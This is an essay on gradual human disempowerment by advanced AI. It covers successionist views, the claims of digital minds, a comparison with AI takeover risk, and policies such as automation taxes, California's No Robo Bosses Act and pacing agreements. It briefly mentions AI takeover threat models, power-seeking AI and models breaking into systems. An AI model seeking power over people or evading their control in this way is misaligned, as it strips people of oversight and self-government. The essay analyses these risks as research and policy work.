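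Very unequal parties can also have good relationships. At the workshop described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, Richard Ngo gave parents and children as an example of what he called "healthy asymmetric" relationships. Small children do well without controlling the household. But parents usually aim to raise adults who can run their own lives, and the baker would remain in the position of a child.

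### Worthy successors

Some people would go further and let machines take over from humans. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec described how people might replace themselves with digital copies of their own minds. He called intelligent machines our "mind children" and was content for humans, as their ageing parents, to fade away.

A more recent advocate is Dan Faggella, an entrepreneur who organised a symposium called "Worthy Successor". According to the Wired report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, he wants AI to become so powerful and wise that you would gladly let it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* describes Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, disagreeing at one of Faggella's events. Carson said AI should be a tool for human flourishing, and Faggella called him brave for coming.

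The idea is less strange than it sounds, since most parents hope their children will outdo them, and few people mind that the world will one day belong to others. If the successors were conscious, kind and happy, and had more of everything we value, it would be hard to explain why only our species should steer the future. But nobody knows how to tell whether an AI is conscious, and if people wrongly concluded that their successors were, they would leave the world to machines that felt nothing. In an interview for Nonzero (2026), Faggella and the writer Robert Wright discussed whether it matters if AI is sentient, and whether AI would have any use for us.

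It also isn't clear who would be entitled to choose. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, replying to Davidson, suggested that a few rich people or governments might choose for everyone. Succession could take so many forms that they might prefer at least one of them to spending resources on people as they are. They might, for example, run a simulation that replays humanity's finest moments, or force everyone to upload to save money. Davidson answered that it would be very cheap to keep everyone now alive, even if each person had eight children.

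Even if everybody agreed to step aside, AI might have talked them into it. Another commenter compared this to the court of Louis XVI, which read Voltaire although he attacked its privileges, because no writer on its own side was nearly as witty. With AI, even a small pro-human group might be able to write as entertainingly as its opponents. The commenter therefore hoped, without being sure, that people would give up power only if that was the right choice. This hope is reasonable if audiences hear both sides, but much less reassuring if the companies that choose what people see want them to step aside.

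Supporters of succession also have to explain why humans must disappear. A future that belonged almost entirely to digital minds could still leave room for humans, and those minds would give up very little.

### What digital minds could claim

In "Sharing the World with Digital Minds", Shulman and Bostrom call a being a super-beneficiary if it is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. They list nine ways a digital mind might qualify, including lower living costs, faster thought and more intense pleasure. In one of their examples, the energy that keeps a person alive for a month could keep ten digital minds alive for a year, which is 120 times as much life.

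A simple utilitarian would conclude that people should give up everything. Shulman and Bostrom don't recommend this, but they show that ordinary principles of fairness also cause trouble. Suppose a country with 100 million people and a million conscious digital minds spends $2 trillion a year on a universal basic income. At first, each person and each digital mind gets nearly $20,000. If the digital minds double every six months, there are just over a billion of them after five years, and an equal payment is about $1,800. That might pay for a server but not for a person's food and rent. If each digital mind also has a vote, people hold only 9% of the votes and can't change the rules.

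To avoid this, the country would have to treat people better than digital minds or limit how fast those minds could copy themselves. Shulman and Bostrom suggest asking whether we would accept the same rule for humans. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would surely limit how many babies people made, or require parents to set aside money first. If people could clone themselves before an election, they might have to share one vote with their clones. Similar rules for digital minds therefore need not come from prejudice.

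They also compare three ways to divide resources: everything to people, everything to super-beneficiaries, or 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to people. By utilitarian standards, the last option is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. By ordinary human standards, it might be more than 90% as good as people keeping everything, because the economy would be so large.

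However, the 0.01% share would give people as much as all of humanity has today only once the economy was 10,000 times its present size. That would take about 13 doublings, or 200 years if the economy doubles every 15 years. A society that adopted this share too early would starve its people.

Shulman and Bostrom think the bargain would be hard to maintain, since digital minds would soon outnumber and outpace the people it protected. One solution would be to create digital minds so that a large majority wanted to uphold it. But this might be wrong in the same way that some people think it would be wrong to genetically engineer children to agree with their parents.

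These claims arise only if digital minds have experiences or interests that matter. In that case, the size of the human share can't be the only measure of how well the future goes.

### Four outcomes that people confuse

Much of the disagreement comes from using "disempowerment" or "replacement" for futures that have little in common.

| Outcome | What happens to people | Who chose it | Main reason for concern |
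|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable retirement | They live well but steer nothing | Perhaps nobody | The wider future may go to waste, and people can't correct mistakes |
| Chosen succession | They deliberately leave the future to successors, perhaps living on beside them | People, after informed reflection | They may have misjudged the successors |
| Unchosen replacement | Machines take over their roles and resources step by step | Nobody, or only a few | The successors may be worthless by the standards of those they replace |
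| Extinction | No biological human remains alive | Possibly nobody | Everyone may die, and humanity's future ends unless other minds continue it |

The outcomes can overlap. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* asks whether humanity would be extinct if only emulations remained. It would be under the definition in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, because no living member of *Homo sapiens* would be left. But if everybody had uploaded willingly and each upload was the same person as before, this could have happened without anyone dying. Comfortable retirement could also come before something worse, if machines later had other uses for the resources that kept people comfortable.

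### How 80,000 Hours treats the problem

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours has an "exploratory" profile of gradual disempowerment, one of the problems it thinks people might spend their careers on. It says that some versions could look like a utopia run by benevolent AI, and that humanity might one day be happy to leave the future to worthy descendants. But it worries that people could hand over control by accident, in a way few of them would endorse, and leave the world to unconscious machines or to digital agents locked in fierce competition.

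80,000 Hours is very uncertain about how likely marginalisation is, partly because the problem is hard to separate from power-seeking AI and from the moral status of digital minds. It is also unsure what would help. It mainly recommends more research, including by historians, economists and political scientists, and thinks some people should probably specialise in the problem.

The profile lists four reasons to disagree:

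- Advanced AI might solve the problem for us, provided we avoid the other risks.
- AI that isn't scheming against people might be very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe.
- There might be no good solutions.
- A future without human control might be as good as other futures, or nearly so.

These objections lead to different conclusions. If there are no good solutions yet, that counts against large projects, but a little research could still show whether solutions exist. If losing control would be harmless, there is nothing to solve. The first objection, that AI might solve the problem later, matters most for anyone deciding what to work on now, because it could hold even if the problem is both likely and terrible.

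### Can the work wait?

Davidson thinks most research on gradual disempowerment can probably wait. He argues that if a power-seeking AI or a group of plotters is about to seize control, people may notice too late, and a powerful opponent will resist whatever they do. Gradual disempowerment would be slower, so people could study it as it happened, with the help of AI far better than today's. If everyone were losing out, everyone would also have a strong reason to stop it.

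The natural objection to waiting is that people may lose the means to respond in the meantime. To respond, they need votes that count, money, independent experts and a public that can agree on something. Gradual disempowerment would weaken all of these.

Suppose the chance of a successful response equals people's understanding of the problem multiplied by the power they still have. Suppose also that understanding starts at 20% and rises by ten percentage points a year until it reaches 100%. If people lose 10% of their remaining power each year, they do best to wait seven or eight years, by which time their chance of success has risen from 20% to 43%. If they lose 30% a year, they do best to act after one year, and after five years their chance has fallen to 12%. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that waiting is justified only if people learn faster than they lose power, even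 when change is slow.

"Gradual" marginalisation may also be quite fast. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a few years. Governments would then face one hard-to-reverse decision after another, and couldn't always leave them to future AI systems. MacAskill and Moorhouse also reject the common view that everything depends on solving alignment.

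Even some people who want more research on the problem think part of it can wait. Raymond Douglas, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, published a list of research ideas in 2025 called *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects*. He would like a formal theory of how a whole civilisation could stay aligned with its members, but his best guess is that we will have to wait for early aligned AGIs to work it out. He also writes that red tape is "basically doomed in the long term, and pretty crucial in the short term". If so, researchers need to find out which barriers are useful soon, while barriers can still hold.

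Research should come early if the chance to do it will disappear. Nobody in 2040 will be able to measure how often officials overruled AI in 2026. Once every town uses AI, researchers also won't be able to compare towns that use it with towns that don't. A theory of how thousands of AI systems should bargain with one another is easier to postpone, because better AI would help develop it and there would be plenty of examples to study.

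Douglas and a commenter disagreed about early work on AI that complements people rather than replacing them. Douglas thinks the period in which a person with AI outperforms AI alone is especially valuable, so worth prolonging. The commenter doubted that such research would delay full automation by much, because making AI more useful to people also attracts more investment in AI generally.

### A comparison with AI takeover

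A rough way to compare two problems is to ask how much good a little more work on each would do:

expected gain = probability × loss × fraction of the risk removed

Suppose the best possible future is worth 100 points and an AI takeover would lose all of them. Suppose also that a takeover has a 10% chance of happening, and that a new research programme could remove 1% of that risk. The programme's expected gain is then 0.1 points (10% × 100 × 1%).

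As an illustration, we can assign comfortable marginalisation a 20% chance. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes three steps towards permanent disempowerment, in which people transfer authority to AI, lose meaningful influence, and then lose every realistic way of regaining it. If each step had a 60% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all three would be about 22%, so 20% isn't an extreme assumption. But all these numbers are invented, and readers can replace them with their own.

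| Danger | Probability | Loss | Fraction removed | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 10% | 100 | 1% | 0.10 |
| Marginalisation, if comfort is nearly all that matters | 20% | 5 | 1% | 0.01 |
| Marginalisation, if control is half of what matters | 20% | 50 | 1% | 0.10 |
| Marginalisation, if nearly all future value is lost | 20% | 90 | 1% | 0.18 |

Only the loss changes in the last three rows. Somebody who thinks the baker's world is nearly as good as it gets should value extra work against takeover ten times as much as extra work against marginalisation. If they think it wastes most of the future, they should value the work against marginalisation almost twice as much as the work against takeover. People with these two views can accept the same forecasts, so better forecasts wouldn't settle their disagreement. If digital minds flourished in a world that people no longer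 controlled, the loss could be negative, in which case preventing that world would do harm.

The ranking also depends on how likely marginalisation is and how much of the risk extra work could remove. Davidson guesses that universal disempowerment despite solved alignment is much the smaller danger. If the probability of marginalisation is accordingly set at 1%, it ranks far below takeover even if the loss is all 100 points. The same is true if nobody can find anything useful to do about it. But early work on a neglected problem may achieve more. Douglas thinks a smart and motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of his projects in 10 to 20 hours. He offered to comment on the first ten one-page plans that people sent him, and later reported receiving seven. If extra work could remove 3% of the risk rather than 1%, marginalisation would rank higher than takeover at any loss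 above about 17 points.

Even people who see no harm in comfortable retirement can't ignore the problem altogether, because the comfort might not last. If 2 of the 20 percentage points ended in extinction, the same programme would be worth 0.02 points for its effect on extinction risk alone, a fifth as much as the work on takeover.

Measures against one problem can also worsen the other, which the comparison ignores. Douglas guesses that a single national AI laboratory would reduce racing and so lower the risk from misaligned AI, but might raise the risk of a coup and leave citizens weaker relative to the state. Suppose such a laboratory lowered the chance of takeover from 10% to 9%, a gain of one point, and raised the chance of marginalisation from 20% to 23%. If marginalisation would be a loss of 5 points, the added risk is an expected loss of only 0.15 points, and the laboratory is a good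 idea. If it would be a loss of 50 points, the expected loss is 1.5 points, and the laboratory does more harm than good. So people who work only on takeover still need a view on how bad marginalisation would be.

### Research that could settle the disputes

Some of these disagreements are about values, so no experiment will resolve them. But the disagreements about what would happen rest on assumptions that researchers could test.

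Douglas most wishes he had time to work on measures of human influence. He wants a varied set of indicators that also accounts for important things that are hard to measure. Governments might have their own reasons to reduce human influence, so others would need to be able to check the results. Organisations that have to meet a target may also improve the number without improving anything else. For instance, a charity could raise its veto rate by vetoing grants at random.

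Measures of influence would be most useful for testing the claim that institutions stop serving people they no longer need. Researchers could follow many towns and companies for years and check whether people got less of what they wanted after AI took over the work. Davidson's case for handing over decisions would look stronger if people could no longer reverse decisions but still got good results. Kulveit and colleagues' fears would look more justified if the results also got worse and nobody could fix them.

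Models that combine economics and politics would test the hope that people can live well as owners. Douglas complains that many models treat property rights as fixed. A better model would let people with new wealth spend it on changing the rules, and let voters respond. It should also allow AI progress to slow or stop, since Jedlička points out that scenarios of gradual disempowerment tend to assume uninterrupted progress. The ownership view would be much more convincing if human owners kept their wealth across a wide range of assumptions about lobbying and voting. If they kept it only when nobody could change the law, the view would be little more than an assumption.

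Whether competition would displace even enhanced people depends on whether groups can cooperate when cooperating puts them at a disadvantage. At the workshop with Ngo, Joe Carlsmith asked whether cooperative strategies can survive against agents that put everything into copying themselves and using up resources. Researchers can now run simulations with hundreds of AI agents. They could give some agents a growth advantage for breaking an agreement, then vary the size of that advantage and how easily others can detect the breach. These experiments could show how much cheating an agreement can withstand, though not what governments would do. They would also test Davidson's belief that a few leaders with truthful advisers could coordinate.

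Experiments on AI representatives could address the dispute between Davidson and Kulveit about loyal assistants. Pairs of representatives could negotiate over a lease or a wage, with one side running on 10, 100 or 10,000 times as much compute as the other. If the weaker side's results soon stopped getting worse as the gap grew, representatives running on little compute might protect most people. If they kept getting worse, even perfectly loyal representatives could not protect ordinary people from whoever owned the most servers. Researchers should also test simple defences, such as the right to walk away or to bargain as a group. The results would also help assess the risk of power concentration by showing whether the owners of large systems could take advantage of everyone else without breaking any law.

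Historians could test whether people who still hold formal power can protect themselves once others no longer need them. Douglas suggests studying Japan's Meiji Restoration, company rule in India, the decline of the British aristocracy and Norway's experience with oil. To avoid picking only cases that fit, historians could first list every group in a region that lost its economic role over a given period. They could then record what power each group held beforehand and ask other researchers who hadn't seen those records to judge how well each group fared. If groups with votes or armed allies did no better than the rest, that would be strong evidence against the hope that people can secure their position in advance.

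## What governments and companies could do in advance

Most proposals for protecting people from marginalisation would work well today. If a government paid everyone an income out of taxes on AI, voters would punish any party that stopped the payments. It is harder to design measures that would still work once people had little bargaining power because nobody needed their labour or feared their protests.

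### Replacing lost wages

In a hypothetical country of 10 million people, machines do all the work. The country's capital is worth $10 trillion, earns 12% a year and grows by 10% a year. The government could pay everyone a fixed basic income, share out the proceeds of a tax on capital income, or set up a public fund that owns a tenth of the capital and pays people part of the fund's value each year. The table shows what each person would receive under each policy, assuming the policy doesn't affect growth.

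| Measure | First year | After 25 years | After 50 years | Fund's share of all capital after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed basic income | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | No fund |
| 5% tax on capital income | $6,000 | $65,000 | $704,000 | No fund |
| Fund that pays out 5% of its value | $5,000 | $27,000 | $147,000 | 2.5% |
| Fund that pays out 2% of its value | $2,000 | $22,000 | $235,000 | 10% |

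A fixed income might keep people fed, but it gives them no share of the growth. The tax pays people the most and doesn't require buying assets, but parliament could repeal it quickly. A fund is expensive to start and must pay out little for decades to keep its share. Politicians can also cut its payments, as Alaska's governor did in 2016 when he halved the dividend from the state's oil fund. A government that collects most of the country's income through its own fund may also have less reason to listen to its citizens.

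Shares in people's own names should be harder to take away, because a government would have to seize them from millions of legal owners. But people can also lose them by selling. In 1992 Russia gave nearly every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies, and many sold theirs cheaply. A ban on selling would prevent this, but it would also stop families from selling shares in an emergency. The shares would have to include private AI companies too, or their owners would fall behind large investors.

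### Why firms might automate too much

All these measures take effect after people have lost their wages. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* that competition makes firms lay off more people than is good even for the firms' owners. Workers are also customers, so each layoff reduces other firms' sales.

Suppose ten firms sell to the same public, and each employs 100 people at $50,000 a year. AI can do a worker's job for $10,000 a year, which saves the firm $40,000. A laid-off worker recovers a fifth of her pay through a new job or benefits, so she loses $40,000 of income. She used to spend half her income on the ten firms' products, so together they lose $20,000 in sales. The firm that laid her off loses only a tenth of this, or $2,000, and its rivals lose the other $18,000.

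Some jobs are harder to automate than others, so suppose the extra cost of fitting AI into the firm rises steadily from nothing for the easiest job to $50,000 for the hardest. Each firm then keeps replacing people until fitting AI to the next job would cost $38,000, which happens once it has automated 76% of its jobs. The owners as a group would earn the most if every firm stopped at $20,000, or 40% of jobs. Each firm would then earn $400,000 a year more than if none had automated, compared with only $76,000 more at 76%.

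Owners can foresee that automating jobs will leave them with fewer customers and still be unable to prevent it. A firm that keeps its workers still loses sales when people laid off by its rivals spend less, and it doesn't get the savings from automating. Firms could promise one another to limit automation, but each would gain by breaking its promise, and its rivals can't easily see how many jobs it has automated.

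Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend a tax on each automated job, equal to the sales that other firms lose:

sales lost per job = wage × fraction of pay not recovered × fraction of income spent on these firms

tax per job = sales lost per job × (1 − 1 ÷ number of firms)

In the example, the lost sales are $50,000 × 0.8 × 0.5 = $20,000, and the tax is $18,000. The table applies the formulas to this tax and the alternatives.

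| Measure | Jobs that firms automate | Best rate for the owners as a group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 40% |
| Basic income, or a tax on profits | 76% | 40% |
| Workers receive half of all profits | 75% | 40% |
| Laid-off workers recover 80% of their pay | 79% | 70% |
| Five firms agree to hold back | 60% in those firms, 76% in the rest | 40% |
| Tax of $18,000 per automated job | 40% | 40% |

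A basic income brings firms more customers however many people they lay off, so it doesn't make the next layoff any less profitable. A profits tax takes the same fraction of the gain from every choice, so the most profitable choice stays the same. Retraining narrows the gap by making layoffs less harmful, but firms automate slightly more. Even if every worker had an AI representative, it could negotiate only with her employer, while most of the damage falls on other firms.

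However, this comparison covers only whether each measure leads firms to automate the right number of jobs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas don't present it as an overall judgment of basic income, which could feed everyone without changing any firm's decision about automation.

The result also depends on several assumptions. At least two firms must compete, because a monopolist would bear the whole loss. Laid-off workers must end up earning less than before. If they moved to better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little and would need a subsidy. Owners must also spend little of their gains on the same firms' products. In the example, the problem disappears if owners spend half of the wage savings on those products.

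This last assumption is the most doubtful when applied to a whole economy. A firm's owners spend or invest the money it saves, perhaps with a company that builds data centres. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think that including other industries would make the problem larger, because laid-off workers cut their spending everywhere. But they model only one industry, so they can't show that the losses elsewhere would exceed the gains. Falling profits alongside mass layoffs would support their theory, but they accept that layoffs haven't yet been large enough to test it.

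The tax would also be hard to apply where it mattered most. A new company that never employed anyone has no automated jobs to count. If it sells only to other machine-run companies, layoffs don't reduce its sales either, and the formula gives a tax of zero. Companies therefore have a self-interested reason to support the tax only while they depend on human customers. If only one country taxed automation, companies might automate abroad instead, unless that country charged a similar tax on imports.

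### Keeping people in decisions

On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed the No Robo Bosses Act. From July 2027, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If an employer relies "primarily" on one, a person must corroborate the decision, and the employer can't use the system's output if that person finds it wrong or can't confirm it. National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* puts the penalty at $500 per violation and notes that unions and employers can waive the rules in their contracts. Workers can't sue under the act itself, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office in *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026), so the state's labour commissioner and public prosecutors enforce it.

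The act protects workers from careless use of software, but an employer can still hand a whole department's work to AI if a manager makes the decision. A companion law requires employers to disclose in mass layoff notices when automation is the main cause and which jobs it is replacing. The state will publish summaries, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. Those summaries could help researchers tell whether AI is causing the fall in junior employment.

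Human review can easily become a formality. A manager may corroborate a dismissal with the same data the software used, so if a faulty scanner recorded a driver as late, the manager may confirm the mistake. The act also doesn't define "primarily", although an employer who claims the software only advised must prove it.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, cited by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, found that motivating people to oversee AI effectively becomes prohibitively expensive as the AI grows more reliable. Suppose a proper review takes $20 of a manager's time and her employer pays her for each mistake she finds. If the software is wrong in one case in 20, a reward of $400 covers her time. If it is wrong in one case in 1,000, the reward has to be $20,000. A $500 fine does little to help, because skipping a $20 review saves the employer money unless officials catch at least one skipped review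 in 25. Prosecutors can seek larger sums, so the real risk to employers may be higher.

Employers could plant mistakes among a system's recommendations to test whether reviewers catch them. Airports test luggage screeners this way, by adding fake images of weapons to X-ray scans. If a manager approves half of the planted recommendations to dismiss someone, she is probably missing real errors too. But she also has to be able to reject a recommendation without risking her own job, which is less likely once she is easy to replace.

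Kulveit and colleagues propose requiring human oversight of critical decisions across society and limiting what AI systems can own and how independently they can act. They also want AI output that people can understand and democratic procedures that are faster and more representative. They say these measures could slow or avert human disempowerment, but concede that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping it.

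California now requires public comments at local government meetings to come from real people, according to the Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). Ireland gave citizens a larger role in 2016, when it asked 99 randomly chosen people to hear evidence on abortion. They recommended legalising it, and two-thirds of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. Lobbyists would struggle to win over such an assembly in advance, because nobody knows who will be in it. But the Irish assembly could only advise, so it had an effect only because politicians chose to listen. An assembly meant to protect people who have no bargaining power would need the right to call a binding vote.

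Sahoo argues that review procedures fail because they depend on skills people will already have lost. In his simulation, they delay the point of no return by 10 to 15 years but don't prevent it, as expected in a model that rules out recovery. More usefully, he proposes protecting budgets for long-term planning so that only a supermajority could cut them, and reserving some important decisions for human deliberation, even where AI would decide faster, so that people stay in practice. The extra time would be well worth it for an order to fire on a crowd, which human soldiers can refuse, but not for routine matters such as parking fines.

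### Slowing AI development

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 a few days later, according to Willison (2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter doesn't commit anyone to anything, and thezvi stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories are asking for a way to coordinate later rather than a slowdown now.

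Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and signed the letter, proposed in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate globally. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed only to letting evaluators in. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators can warn the public that AI research is speeding up, but they can't slow it down, and a company may limit what they publish, as Anthropic did with METR's review.

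The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, makes more detailed promises. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to monitor their models, set up internal teams to check the monitoring, hire outside auditors and put a board committee in charge. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the companies have no common auditor or test method.

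The companies have since agreed on some dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, after a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies would form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the month. They are to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and aim to hold their first board reviews by then. A new federal task force should report on AI's risks and opportunities at about the same time, based on the 120-day deadline given in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

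The accord covers hacking, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems they shouldn't. It barely addresses marginalisation, and replacing every office worker in the country with AI would not violate it.

Pacing is more relevant, although its supporters mainly fear AI that improves itself faster than anyone can control. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman suggests that companies may have to slow down to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities. Extra years would also let governments build a public fund or find out which kinds of human review are effective. But a slowdown doesn't protect people unless they use the time. It could also help the leading company by keeping rivals from catching up.

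A slowdown also has to come early. A company that stops alone loses customers to its competitors, so governments have to be able to make all the companies stop. This will be harder once the companies are richer and governments depend on their systems.

### Should protections be hard to undo?

People who expect to lose bargaining power could write protections into a constitution while they still have it. They would also face weaker opposition now. In the hammer factory example, the companies had 20 times as much reason to fight a higher tax on profits once they had replaced their workers.

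But a rule designed to protect people for centuries can also turn out to be a bad one. The framers of the US Constitution barred Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808, and they ruled out amending that clause any sooner. Congress passed a ban that took effect on the first possible day. The framers also provided that no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent, and they set no end date for that rule. California, with about 39 million people, still has as many senators as Wyoming, with fewer than 600,000.

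Nobody knows enough about AI yet to write detailed rules that should last that long. In 2025 Newsom vetoed a broader version of the No Robo Bosses Act, which also covered hiring and promotion. He objected that it placed notification duties on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools", according to HR Dive. Legislators narrowed the bill and passed it a year later. They may have narrowed it too far, since it no longer protects job applicants, but they can still change it. If the broader version had been part of the state constitution, correcting it would have required a statewide vote.

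Permanent rules can also deprive people of benefits. Suppose a constitution required a doctor to approve every cancer diagnosis. If AI alone later missed 1 cancer in 100, and doctors who overruled it raised that to 2, the rule would cause one more missed cancer for every 100 patients with the disease.

Rivals with fewer restrictions are a further risk. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed both the No Robo Bosses Act and the law on layoff notices because of compliance costs and possible penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). A country facing such rivals could more easily keep a protection with a fixed cost, such as a basic income that covers food and housing. A rule requiring people to check one machine decision in ten might last only if every major country adopted it or a singleton imposed it.

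It therefore makes sense to entrench people's power to decide and leave the details open. A constitution could guarantee that at least 5% of capital income is shared equally among all adults, and let parliament choose which taxes to use. It could also reserve the vote for individuals who can't copy themselves before an election. A review every 20 years would help correct mistakes, but it would also give powerful companies a regular chance to get these protections removed. Requiring a referendum to weaken them would make that harder, as long as voters could still get honest information.

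### Measures that suit more than one view

People who disagree about the future can still support some of the same measures. The table shows which views give the strongest reasons for each one.

| Measure | Views that favour it | Would it work once people had little bargaining power? |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining and wage insurance | People will still be needed as workers | No, because there would be few jobs to return to |
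| Tax on automated jobs | People will still be needed as workers | Only while firms need human customers |
| Shares in people's own names | Ownership, failing institutions, concentrated power | Yes, if courts still enforce property rights |
| Affordable uploading, with rights for uploads | Enhancement | Only if uploads can enforce their rights |
| Outside audits of whom AI systems obey | Misaligned AI and concentrated power, ownership | Only if the companies can't choose or dismiss the auditors |
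| Tools to slow AI development | Nearly all, except the view that workers will be fine | Probably not, so people would have to use them early |
| Human control of police and armies | Ownership, failing institutions, misaligned AI and concentrated power | Yes, because it is itself a form of bargaining power |

Retraining is cheap enough to be worthwhile even for people who doubt that jobs will last. Paying for uploading is much harder to justify unless one expects brain emulation to arrive in time and accepts that an upload is the same person as the original.

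Most of the other protections depend on human control of police and armies, since shares and constitutional rights are worth little if nobody will enforce them. But if a president alone commanded automated forces, other citizens would have no more protection than if the machines commanded themselves. A law could require several independently elected officials to approve the use of force at home. This would slow the response to an emergency, but it would prevent any one person from turning the machines on everyone else.
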